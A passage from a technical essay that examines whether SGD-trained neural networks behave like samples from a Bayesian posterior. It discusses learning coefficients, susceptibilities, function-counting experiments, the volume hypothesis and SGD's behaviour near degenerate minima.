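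*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) shows that the learning coefficient depends on which changes to the weights a researcher allows. The example is addition modulo p, where the network scores each possible answer y for the inputs a and b. A lookup table stores separate scores for each of the p² input pairs. Adding the same constant to all the scores for a pair doesn't change the predictions, so there are p²(p − 1) independent ways to change them. A shared rule uses scores that depend only on y − a − b, so there are only p − 1 independent ways to change its predictions. For p = 5 the counts are 100 and 4, which give learning coefficients of 50 and 2 for the same predictions.

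So far this supports the premise, but the count also depends on which weight changes are possible. If the shared rule sits inside a larger model whose weights can also alter each answer separately, the count around it is 100, the same as for the lookup table, although the network still computes its answers by the shared rule. Lžičař found the same dependence in trained networks. An ordinary network with two hidden layers had a count of 100 for p = 5 when all its weights could vary, and 4 when Lžičař kept only the changes that respect the shared rule. Untrained networks with random weights gave the same counts, so the counts did not measure what the networks had learned.

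These counts are ranks of a curvature matrix, so they ignore the size of each curvature and everything beyond second order. Posterior averages depend on both, so Lžičař's result doesn't refute the premise. It does show that the premise is incomplete until someone specifies which weights may vary. Baker and colleagues do this by freezing every weight outside one attention head, and their results depend on that choice.

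Lžičař also tested whether geometry can identify the right mechanism when it is already known. The test used small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, in which two directions of internal activity carry each intermediate result. Lžičař measured how well small changes along a candidate pair of directions could account for the effect of removing the true pair, on inputs not used in the fit. The true pair had almost no error, and the other pairs that the programs use had relative errors of at least 0.67. But the best of 500 random pairs came fairly close, with errors between 0.009 and 0.058, and at the final output step all 500 did as well as the true pair.

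#### What do the averages add to the value at w*?

The third premise is true, with a qualification that Elliott and Murfet derive themselves. When the minimum is not degenerate, the posterior average of an observable φ is

⟨φ⟩ = φ(w*) + (a correction of order 1/nβ)

The first term is the value at the trained weights, and all the information about the geometry is in the correction. In the one-weight network, the loss is zero at both minima, but with nβ at 10,000 and negligible localisation, the average loss is 0.00005 near −1 and about half that near +1. The average loss therefore distinguishes two networks that have the same loss at w*.

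A benchmark loss is not zero at w*, so its average over the samples is the trained network's own loss plus the average difference between the sampled networks' loss and that loss. This difference may not be small in a large network. For the training loss it is λ/nβ, where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and *Patterning in Practice* uses an nβ of 300. An LLC of 30 would then add 0.1 to the average loss, while random guessing between two responses gives a loss of 0.69.

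Susceptibilities avoid this mixing because they are covariances, and a constant such as φ(w*) drops out of a covariance. But at a non-degenerate minimum, their leading term is the classical influence function. To detect higher-order features of the loss surface, Elliott and Murfet recommend observables whose gradient is zero at w*, such as the excess loss.

Differences in curvature between examples can give them different susceptibilities even when the third derivative of the average loss is zero. The structured susceptibilities that Baker and colleagues found are therefore not "direct evidence" that third derivatives of the loss matter, although Elliott and Murfet describe them that way. Suppose two equally common examples have losses 0.6w² and 0.4w². The average loss is 0.5w², whose third derivative is zero, but its susceptibilities to the two examples are −0.1/(nβ)² and +0.1/(nβ)². Elliott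 and Murfet's formula includes this effect, but they set it aside because it averages to zero over the data.

The last premise is that researchers can compute a covariance over samples even at a degenerate minimum, where the classical formula fails. This is a good practical reason to work with posterior averages, but the resulting derivative measures how the average would change and does not by itself show how w* would change.

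### What a Bayesian learner would do and what the network does

A susceptibility describes how a Bayesian learner whose weights are kept near w* by a Gaussian would respond to changed training data. It does not describe what the deployed network does on an input, which can be found by running the network once at w*.

SGD's response to the changed data is different again. When the input (1, −1) was added to the two-weight network's training data, the Bayesian influence function predicted only a small shift, whose size depended on γ, but continuing SGD on the enlarged dataset would eventually bring the output to 0. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) draws the same distinction between the response that Baker and colleagues estimate and "what the network does when training actually continues". Repeating the continued training also shows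 how much the response varies from one continuation to the next, whereas an estimate of a posterior average varies only through sampling error.

The usual vocabulary makes the difference easy to miss. Baker and colleagues describe a head as "suppressing" a token based on a covariance over disturbed copies of the head. The word suggests a stronger claim, that the head lowers the token's probability in the trained network. The natural test of that claim is to ablate the head at w* and see whether the token's probability rises.

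Covariances and interventions are more closely connected when the sampler changes only one head's weights. Ji and colleagues show that perturbing a head's weights gives exactly the same predictions as keeping the trained weights and replacing the head's output with the perturbed head's output. Each sample is therefore a random intervention on w*. A covariance pools many of these interventions, which is why Ji and colleagues say that geometric measurements alone cannot identify which computation has changed. To identify it, they split the change in the head's output into parts that encode known quantities, such as the type of the last unmatched bracket, and check which part produces the effect.

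## Whether SGD finds the functions that the posterior favours

The typical-draw claim concerns the whole posterior, including regions far from w*. Researchers have mostly tested it by comparing functions instead of weights, because many weight settings give the same outputs. A function here is the list of answers that a network gives on a fixed set of inputs. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with weights drawn from the prior computes f. If the posterior keeps only networks that make no mistakes on the training set S, then

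P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

for every f that fits S, and zero for every other f. P(S) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit. P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that training from random starting weights ends at f. The claim is that the two probabilities are roughly equal.

### Counting the functions that training reaches

The idea grew out of work on untrained networks. In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. They drew its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up. The network can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions, but some were far more common than others. A curve fitted to the counts implies that the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.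 The common functions were all simple, meaning that their outputs compress well. To apply this to trained networks, the researchers had to assume that SGD samples almost uniformly from the weights that give zero training error.

Two of them then tested that assumption with two colleagues in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020). In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They used 10,000 MNIST training images and stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. They then recorded the network's answers on 100 test images as a string of zeros and ones, and repeated the procedure a million times. The share of runs that end in a given string estimates P_SGD for the function it represents. There are about 10³⁰ possible strings, so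 if SGD were equally likely to produce each one, practically no string would turn up twice.

The Bayesian side needs a different method, because random weights almost never fit 10,000 images. Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs on any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A randomly initialised network becomes one as its hidden layers grow infinitely wide, because each output is then a sum of very many small random contributions. The architecture determines a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the outputs on inputs x and x′. Write K for the matrix of kernel values among the training inputs, k* for the vector of values between a test input and the training inputs, y for the training labels (coded as −1 and 1) and σ² for a noise variance. The posterior for the output on the test input x is then Gaussian, with

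mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

A similar formula gives the joint distribution over all 100 test images. The researchers drew a million samples from it, labelled each output by whether it was positive, and counted the resulting strings of labels as before.

The two sets of counts agreed closely. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in each sample, and each one's probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The researchers found similar, though often looser, correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews and a small network on ionosphere measurements,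 and also when they replaced plain SGD with Adam and three other variants.

This agreement is less remarkable than the figure of 10³⁰ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, both under SGD and under the posterior, so the product of the individual error rates is a good estimate of how often several images are misclassified together. If SGD and the posterior have similar error rates on each of the 100 images, they will automatically agree on the probabilities of hundreds of strings. The experiment is therefore closer to a comparison of 100 error rates, most of them small, than to 913 separate confirmations.

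### Where the agreement weakens

Mingard and colleagues conclude that the posterior determines SGD's behaviour "to first order", but acknowledge measurable second-order differences. With Adam and a cross-entropy loss, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. The posterior doesn't depend on batch size or learning rate, so it can't match all of these runs.

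Label noise made a much bigger difference. When the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels, the functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. The trained networks had an average test error of 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The proposed explanation is that with clean labels a few functions occupy so much of weight space that almost any reasonable search will end at one of them. Noisy labels weaken this bias, so other influences on training start to matter.

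That explanation limits how far the result extends. Language models learn from text in which the next token is often unpredictable, and they don't fit it with zero error, so in this respect they resemble the noisy experiment more than the clean one.

It is also doubtful that the Gaussian process approximates the posterior of a real network well. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that it requires infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues chose wide layers to stay near the infinite-width limit, and they cite evidence that the approximation gives accurate prior probabilities for the functions of finite networks. This defence is fair as far as outputs are concerned.

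The more serious problem for interpretability is that the kernel, which fixes the similarities between inputs in the infinite-width limit, depends on the architecture and the inputs but not on the labels. There are therefore no learned detectors or circuits to find in that limit, whereas hidden units in a finite network can learn to detect whatever helps predict the labels. Even if SGD matched a Gaussian process perfectly, we would learn almost nothing from the match about which circuits SGD builds.

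The two calculations also condition on different things. P_B, as defined above, includes any network whose answers are correct, while the Gaussian process formula requires outputs close to −1 or 1, which also excludes networks that are only barely correct. For cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues did condition on correct answers alone, but this required another approximation, and the correlation was weaker.

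### Training by random guessing

The most direct way to sample P_B is to draw weights at random and keep the first network that fits the training data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) and called the method guess-and-check. They found that, with very few training examples, it reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They attributed generalisation mainly to volume, proposing that, among the weights that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more space. This is now known as the volume hypothesis.

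Peleg and Hein traced much of the similarity between SGD and guess-and-check to a poor choice of starting weights for SGD. They produced 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. Weights this large make the network's outputs large, so the loss and its gradient are close to zero as soon as the answers are right, and training practically stops. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess-and-check did not change, because rescaling a layer of this network doesn't alter its classifications.

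They also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted the training data perfectly, but further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them. So for this task, SGD moves from typical fitting networks towards ones that generalise better and occupy little volume. Making the networks wider improved SGD's results but not those of guess-and-check, and making them deeper tended to worsen both.

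These experiments involve tiny datasets for an unavoidable reason. A function chosen at random gets n binary labels right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which for 32 labels is about one in four billion. Peleg and Hein could go no further than 32 images, while Mingard and colleagues used 10,000. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, worked in between these sizes. They restricted every weight to −1 or 1 and used a random walk that steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. The amount of steering needed reveals how many networks have each combination. From this they read off the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors. These are the results for their basic network, with about 76,000 weights, on all ten MNIST digits:

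| Training images | Typical random network | SGD | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 |

Pakman and colleagues suggest that this resolves the dispute, with SGD's own bias mattering most when data are scarce and volume mattering more as the data grow. The first part is well supported, since the gap fell sharply between 30 and 300 images for all three architectures on both datasets. Between 300 and 600 images, however, it shrank in only three of the six cases and grew slightly in the rest, and SGD's accuracy often varied by several points from run to run. The gap never closed, and it is still unknown whether it would with more data. Some of these calculations already took more than 600 hours. Pakman and colleagues also describe another 2026 study, by Yang and colleagues, which used larger datasets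 and found that in many models the typical low-loss network generalises at least as well as the one SGD finds.

Theory doesn't give a single answer either. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, which recovers a low-rank matrix from a few measurements by learning several matrices whose product equals it. They proved that for certain activation functions, including none, guess-and-check gets worse as the matrices grow wider, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent from small starting weights does well on this problem.

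In the linear case, the entries of a product of very wide random matrices behave like independent Gaussian variables, so measuring some of them gives no information about the rest. The posterior and gradient descent provably disagree in this limit, which is the same one that produces the Gaussian process. But Alexander and colleagues also proved that guess-and-check becomes perfect as depth increases if the network has no activation function and the prior is suitably normalised.

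*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a more favourable theorem for ReLU networks. It applies to a network of width W and depth D, drawn uniformly from all those that fit n examples, when a smaller network of width w and depth d could explain the data. The random network's error rate is then at most about wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors and constants. The network has about W²D weights, so this bound improves on one based on the number of weights when w and d are small. If W is 1,000, D is 10, w is 10 and d is 3, then wdWD is 300,000, compared with 10 million weights. The bound holds because a small network can sit inside a large one in an enormous number of ways. The theorem explains how a typical posterior draw could generalise, but it does not establish whether SGD produces typical draws.

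### Posteriors of finite networks

Researchers can also sample the posterior of a finite network with Monte Carlo methods. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found that averaging predictions over such samples gave worse results than a single network trained by SGD. The results improved considerably when they sampled a cold posterior, which is tempered to concentrate more on the most probable weights. If SGD resembles sampling from a posterior, that posterior therefore seems to be colder than the one Bayes' rule prescribes.

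Izmailov and colleagues used a sampler that takes far more compute, and found little evidence of this effect. They traced the effect largely to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. In their experiments, the ordinary posterior average was more accurate than both a single SGD network and an average over several independently trained ones, but it did surprisingly badly on corrupted images.

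These accuracy comparisons are weak tests of the typical-draw claim, because averaging the predictions of many networks usually improves them. A posterior average can therefore beat an SGD network that is a typical draw from the posterior. Comparing the posterior average with an average over many SGD runs is fairer. Izmailov and colleagues found that these two averages gave noticeably different predictive distributions. Their chains still gave different distributions for some of the weights, but this result is the best direct evidence from a realistic finite network, and it suggests that SGD and the posterior do not agree exactly.

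*Almost Bayesian* (2025) also uses temperature. It compares many small networks trained on a simple two-dimensional dataset with samples from SGLD, and groups the solutions into clusters. One cluster was more common among the SGD solutions than in the sampled posterior, and the two distributions nearly matched only after tempering with an exponent of 0.5. That exponent was chosen by checking how well different values fitted SGD's results, so the match shows that adjusting one number can remove most of the difference in this small case, but not that the same number would work elsewhere.

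For language models, nobody can count functions in this way. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead estimated the volume of the region around one trained network, Pythia-31M, where predictions stay nearly the same. They moved away from w* in random directions and measured how far they could go before the average divergence from the original predictions reached 0.01 nats. From these distances they estimated that randomly drawn starting weights would have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in the region.

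The volume estimate is itself uncertain. Nearly all of the volume can lie along a few unusually long directions, and a simple random search will probably miss them and give an estimate millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by favouring flat directions, but they don't know how close their estimate is to the true value.

A tiny probability is not evidence against the volume hypothesis, which depends on how a network compares with others that fit the data equally well. In the one relevant experiment, they trained an image classifier to fit its training data but do badly on a separate set of images. Its volume was smaller than that of a normally trained classifier, as the hypothesis predicts, but this doesn't show that SGD reaches regions in proportion to their volume. The estimate also covers only the neighbourhood of one weight setting, w*. *Sharp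 Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that many small minima can together hold a large volume, so the size of the region around w* may be a poor guide to the function's total probability.

Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample from the Bayesian posterior, partly because SGD spreads differently from a posterior sampler within a single low-loss region. They endorse a weaker claim, that the probability of training ending in one of several separate regions is proportional to that region's prior volume. The one-weight network with minima at −1 and +1 is a counterexample if the regions are the low-loss intervals, since far more runs end near −1 than that interval's share of the volume would predict. Whether such cases are common in large networks is an open question.

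### From the typical network to the deployed one

Comparing probabilities over functions can't reveal how often SGD finds each of two mechanisms that give the same answers. In the one-weight network, for example, both minima compute the same function, so P_SGD and P_B are both 1, even though SGD and the posterior divide their probability between the minima very differently.

Even if SGD drew mechanisms with exactly the posterior's probabilities, an average over the posterior could misdescribe the trained network. Suppose 90% of the posterior uses mechanism A and 10% uses mechanism B. One training run would have a 10% chance of producing a network that uses B, and ten runs would have a 65% chance of producing at least one. If removing a certain attention head raises the loss by 1 in networks that use A and by 0 in networks that use B, the average increase is 0.9, which is wrong for both kinds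 of network.

How much this matters depends on how often training runs differ. They can differ in ability, as the PolyPythias models did when they agreed only moderately on individual test answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs with the same data and settings, in which the seed determined only some of the starting weights and the order of the examples. The variance in scores between runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report.

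*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports a more extreme case from robotics. It tested several kinds of control network on a low-cost robot arm, including two copies of Diffusion Policy trained on the same 100 demonstrations with different seeds. One copy succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The other failed all 10, and failed 10 more when the researchers retested it. However, Diffusion Policy was the least repeatable method in the study. The researchers found no statistically distinguishable difference between the trained versions of π0.5, a pretrained network whose seed affected only the sampling order and noise.

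Two networks with different scores may still use the same mechanism, with one carrying it out less accurately. Most of the evidence on mechanisms comes from small networks that researchers can analyse in detail. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) examined networks trained to add numbers modulo a fixed number. The networks represented the numbers as points on a circle. To add two numbers, some networks multiplied the points' coordinates to find the angle of the sum, while others used the midpoint between the points. Small changes to the training settings or the starting weights could lead to a different algorithm, and some networks ran several in parallel.

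Other mechanisms seem more stable, such as the induction circuit that Baker and colleagues identified in all four of their training runs. But four runs is a small sample. If only half of all runs developed this circuit, there would still be about a 6% chance of all four having it.

The typical-draw claim would be most useful to someone who knows how a network was trained but can't examine it. In the example above, that person should be 90% confident that the network uses A. An auditor with access to w* can learn more by intervening on the network. Suppose an intervention indicates B in 95% of networks that use B and in 5% of those that use A. A result indicating B then raises the probability of B from 10% to 68%, and a second independent test with the same result raises it to almost 98%.

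## Whether SGD near a minimum moves like a posterior sampler

The SGD-as-sampler claim is about how the weights move during a single training run. Late in training, the weights jitter around a low region of the loss because every batch gives a slightly different gradient. If this jitter had the posterior's distribution, researchers could use late checkpoints as samples instead of running SGLD. The experiments in which SGD and the posterior agree over functions don't settle this, because they recorded only the answers that each run ended with.

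### The spread of SGD around a quadratic minimum

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, calculated how widely SGD spreads around a minimum when the learning rate stays constant. One weight is enough to show the argument. Put the minimum at w = 0 and let the average loss be ½hw², where h is the curvature. The gradient on a batch of b examples is hw plus a random error. If c is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, the error has variance c/b. One SGD step is then

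wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh) wₜ − η × error

The first term shrinks the displacement from the minimum, and the second adds new randomness. After many steps the two effects balance, and the variance v of the weight stays the same from one step to the next:

v = (1 − ηh)² v + η²c/b

Solving for v gives ηc / (bh(2 − ηh)), which for small ηh is approximately

v ≈ ηc / (2bh)

The posterior for this loss is proportional to exp(−½nhw²) when the prior is broad, so its variance is 1/(nh). The two variances are equal if η = 2b/(nc). At any other learning rate, SGD has the spread of a tempered posterior with inverse temperature

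nβ = 2b / (ηc)

With a single weight, then, SGD always samples from some tempered posterior. Larger batches and smaller learning rates make it colder.

With many weights, the curvature becomes the Hessian H, and the noise and the spread become covariance matrices C and Σ. The result of Mandt and colleagues is

ΣH + HΣ = (η/b) C

The posterior's covariance matrix is (nH)⁻¹. Substituting this for Σ makes the left-hand side 2/n times the identity matrix, so SGD matches the posterior only if C is a multiple of the identity, meaning that the gradient noise has the same variance in every direction. Momentum doesn't help, because it changes the size of Σ but not its shape.

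The derivation rests on four assumptions:

- The gradient noise is Gaussian, which is plausible for large batches.
- Its covariance is the same throughout the region that SGD visits.
- The steps are small enough for a continuous random motion to approximate them.
- The loss is quadratic in that region, with positive curvature in every direction.

Mandt and colleagues found that the predicted covariance closely matched that of actual SGD runs for a linear regression on wine-quality data. They also proved that SGD samples the exact posterior if each gradient is first multiplied by (2b/n)C⁻¹, which makes the steps smaller in noisier directions. They wanted to tune SGD so that it would sample with little computation. Their work therefore shows that SGD can approximately sample the posterior, but not that it does so in ordinary training.

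### Gradient noise that follows the curvature

In neural networks, SGD's gradient noise tends to be larger in directions of higher curvature. A theoretical reason to expect this is that the covariance of the gradients equals the Hessian at the minimum when the loss is a negative log probability and the network's probabilities are exactly right. Real networks satisfy this condition only roughly, but the identity is a useful test case.

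Suppose two directions have curvatures of 100 and 1, the training set has 10,000 examples, and C = H. The curvature cancels in the formula for v, which gives η/(2b) in both directions. Mandt and colleagues derive the single learning rate that brings SGD closest to the posterior, η = 2bd/(n tr C), where d is the number of weights and tr C is the sum of the noise variances. This rate gives the following spreads:

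| | Curvature 100 | Curvature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior variance | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| SGD variance | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| Share of the posterior's average excess loss | 50% | 50% |
| Share of SGD's average excess loss | 99% | 1% |

The posterior is 100 times as variable in the flat direction as in the steep one, while SGD is equally variable in both. Changing the temperature can't remove this difference, because it multiplies both posterior variances by the same factor.

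The total excess loss happens to be the same for both, 0.0001, so a local learning coefficient computed from SGD checkpoints would be correct, at 1. But the covariance between two losses that vary along the flat direction would be about 50 times too small, and so would any Bayesian influence function that depends on it. Agreement on the average loss is therefore weak evidence that checkpoints can be used in place of posterior samples. SGLD avoids the problem when its steps are small, because the noise it adds is isotropic.

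Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proposed that batch noise moves SGD towards minima with high Bayesian evidence, which are both deep and broad. They measured the strength of the noise by ηn/b, where η is the learning rate, n is the size of the training set and b is the batch size, and predicted that the best batch size would be proportional to both η and n. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the best batch size was proportional to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that the noise is not isotropic and that its covariance depends on the weights. Their experiment supports the idea that noise helps SGD avoid sharp minima, but accuracy alone can't show whether the weights follow the posterior distribution.

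The assumption of small steps matters because, with large steps, SGD can differ from a posterior sampler by much more than a wrong spread. *SGD Can Converge to Local Maxima* constructs toy losses for which SGD converges to a maximum of the loss. A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose half the batches have the loss 0.45w² and the other half have −0.5w². The average loss is −0.025w², which has a maximum at zero. With a learning rate of 1, a batch of the first kind multiplies w by 0.1 and a batch of the second kind doubles it, so an average pair of steps shrinks w to a fifth of its size. SGD therefore converges to zero, where the posterior density is lower than anywhere nearby. This is a worst case and needs an unusually large learning rate.

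### Sliding and sticking in degenerate valleys

Degenerate minima violate the assumption of positive curvature in every direction. Corlouer and Macé studied some of the simplest networks that have them in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*. Each network outputs Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in one or two weights. The input x and the target y are independent standard Gaussian variables, so the best possible prediction is always 0, and the loss is Q(w)² up to a scale factor and an additive constant.

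In these networks, the covariance of the gradient noise equals the Hessian of the average loss at every minimum. The loss on one example is ½(y − Qx)². At a minimum, where Q is zero, its gradient is −xy∇Q. Since xy has variance 1, the noise covariance is ∇Q∇Qᵀ. The Hessian is also ∇Q∇Qᵀ, so directions without curvature have no gradient noise.

Corlouer and Macé used a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20. In the two-weight cases, they started 1,000 runs at random points along a valley of zero loss and ran each for 5,000 steps. The table gives the standard values of λ.

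| Loss | Where the posterior eventually concentrates | What SGD did |
|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)² (w − w₀)⁴ | w₀, where λ is 1/4 (1/2 at −w₀) | Almost all runs crossed to w₀ |
| (w + w₀)⁴ (w − w₀)⁶ | w₀, where λ is 1/6 (1/4 at −w₀) | No run crossed from −w₀ |
| (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁² | The origin, where λ is 1/3 (1/2 elsewhere in the valley) | Runs slid towards the origin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁⁴ | The origin, where λ is 1/4 with multiplicity 2 (1/4 with multiplicity 1 elsewhere in the valley) | Runs stuck where they were |

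The top row uses the loss of the one-weight network from earlier, with its minima moved further apart. With the minima at −1 and +1 and small steps, SGD never crossed the peak between them. Corlouer and Macé put them at −1.8 and +1.8, and nearly all of their 10,000 runs left the steep minimum within 500 steps. The runs left for a different reason than a posterior sampler would, although the behaviour looks similar. The curvature at −1.8 is 3.6⁴, or about 168. At a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies a small displacement from the minimum by 1 − 1.68, or −0.68, so the weight overshoots every time and an unusual batch can throw it over the peak. Moving the minima apart raises the peak, which would slow a posterior sampler down, but it also makes the minimum steeper, which made escape easier for SGD. At learning rates below about 0.007, the runs stayed in the steep minimum.

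When both minima are degenerate, every example's gradient is zero at both. SGD then has almost no noise to help it escape from −w₀, and adding momentum made no difference.

#### Why one valley lets SGD slide

In both two-weight landscapes, the loss is zero all along the line w₁ = 0. The loss (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² curves upwards on either side of this line, and batch noise keeps pushing w₁ off it. Away from the line, the loss is lower closer to the origin, so the next gradient step moves w₂ slightly towards zero as it returns w₁ to the line. As these steps repeat, the run zigzags towards the origin.

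The formula for v gives the speed of this slide. Near the valley, the average loss is about ½w₂⁴w₁², so the curvature and the noise variance across the valley are both w₂⁴, and the variance of w₁ is η/(2b). The slope along the valley is 2w₂³w₁². Multiplying its average by the learning rate gives an inward movement per step of about

(η²/b) w₂³

Corlouer and Macé observed that SGD becomes very slow near the origin. After 5,000 steps the runs had not reached it, and their distribution along the valley did not match the posterior. They conjecture that the two distributions would agree after infinite time.

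For the loss (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴, the walls of the valley have no curvature at the floor. The gradient of every example is zero there, so no batch can start SGD zigzagging between the walls. SGD therefore disagrees with the posterior, which is concentrated near the origin, but the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Averaged over w₁, the posterior density along this valley falls off only as 1/|w₂|, compared with 1/w₂² in the valley where SGD slides, so the posterior's concentration near the origin grows only logarithmically with the amount of data.

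These landscapes have at most two weights, and the networks' outputs are linear in the data. Corlouer and Macé also point out that large language models usually stop training before they converge, often near saddle points, where the loss still decreases in some directions. The examples refute any general claim that SGD finds the most degenerate minimum available, but they don't show how often large networks get stuck.

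### What could draw SGD to a singular point

In the discussion of Ege Erdil's blog post *My impression of singular learning theory*, a commenter saw no mechanism that would attract SGD to singular points. The commenter accepted that SGD might favour broad basins, but singular learning theory predicts a more specific preference for the places where broad valleys meet. The simplest example is the loss u²v², whose two valleys cross at the origin.

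Erdil replied that no further mechanism is needed, because the long-run distribution of SGD is proportional to exp(−βL) for some constant β, and there are many more low-loss weights near the crossing than near any other point of the valleys. The second claim is right, but the first assumes what is in dispute. SGD has that distribution only if its noise is isotropic and equally strong everywhere. Asked for a derivation, Erdil conceded that departures from this condition make a rigorous one difficult, but expected their effect to be negligible in practice. Another participant cited a paper suggesting that the effect is not negligible.

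A participant in the same discussion calculated the learning rate SGD would need to match the ordinary posterior. It should be about 2b/(nc), as in the one-weight derivation, with c roughly one divided by the number of weights. For a model with a billion weights that trains on 20 billion tokens in batches of a million, this gives a learning rate of about 100,000. At a more realistic rate of 0.1, the same formula makes SGD's distribution a million times colder than the posterior. The participant called this "a pretty bad prediction" and suspected that in practice a small learning rate leads to the lowest loss available.

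For a sampler with isotropic noise, there is now a much better answer to the objection. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies the continuous-time process

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB

where V is the loss measured from its minimum and B is Brownian motion. As β grows, the process stays ever closer to the set where V is zero, and the question is how it moves within that set.

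Larsson's main example is V = x²ʲy²ᵏ, starting on the x-axis. The coordinate y fluctuates quickly around zero, while x changes slowly. The force on x is −β ∂V/∂x, which equals −2jβV/x. Averaged over the fast fluctuations of y, βV is 1/(2k), the same value that appeared in the hand calculation of the learning coefficient. The average force on x is therefore

−(j/k) / x

This pulls x towards zero, and the pull grows without limit as x gets closer. If j is larger than k, the process reaches the y-axis, the more degenerate axis, and stays on it. If j and k are equal, as they are for u²v², it stops where the axes cross.

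The general theorem divides the zero-loss set into layers according to λ and the multiplicity, and gives a candidate for the limiting motion on each layer. This motion can leave a layer only by reaching a more singular one or by leaving the region under study. Larsson does not prove that the original process converges to this limit. The theorem also requires an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks. Larsson describes the case of noise proportional to the Hessian as a particularly interesting open problem.

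That open problem is the most important one for SGD. In the valley where Corlouer and Macé's runs slid, Larsson's formula gives an inward force of 2/w₂, which grows stronger near the origin. SGD's inward movement is proportional to w₂³, so it fades there. Both processes move inward, but the one Larsson's formula describes reaches the singular point, while SGD only approaches it more and more slowly.

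For u²v², the mechanism that the commenter asked for can be worked out exactly. Let the network output uvx and learn from the same random data. Write s for the batch average of x(y − uvx). An SGD step adds ηsv to u and ηsu to v, and multiplying out gives

u² − v² → (u² − v²)(1 − η²s²)

Every step with a nonzero s shrinks the difference between u² and v² as long as ηs is small. A run that starts in the valley v = 0, far from the crossing, therefore drifts towards the crossing. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20, u takes about 280,000 steps to halve, and halving the learning rate quadruples that number.

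So batch noise can draw SGD to a singular point, but only if the noise persists. If the right answers were always 0 instead of random, s would be zero throughout the valley, and SGD would stay wherever it first arrived. Text is unpredictable enough that the noise persists in language models, but it is much less clear whether they train long enough for such slow drifts to matter.

Erdil also asked why it matters which weights SGD reaches if they all compute the same function. This is a fair question for predicting generalisation. But it matters for interpretability which weights SGD reaches, because the measures computed from the localised posterior depend on the weights as well as the function.

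### A tempered posterior with limits on access

*Almost Bayesian* proposes that SGD near a degenerate minimum samples a tempered posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker start from the observation that, late in training, a network's distance from its earlier position grows as a power of time below 1/2, the exponent for Brownian motion.

Their explanation treats the low-loss region as a porous material. The local learning coefficient λ describes how much space the pores contain, and a second number, the spectral dimension dₛ, describes how quickly a wandering particle fills that space. The two combine into a diffusion coefficient

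D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/dₛ)

where ξ is the length scale over which the researcher averages the motion. If D is constant in some region, the steady state there is

p(w) ∝ exp(−γL(w)/D)

where γ is a constant that sets the strength of the gradient. This is a tempered posterior with a flat prior and an inverse temperature of γ/D. Because D depends on how freely SGD can move, the result says that SGD concentrates more heavily than the posterior in some regions, since it can't realistically reach others.

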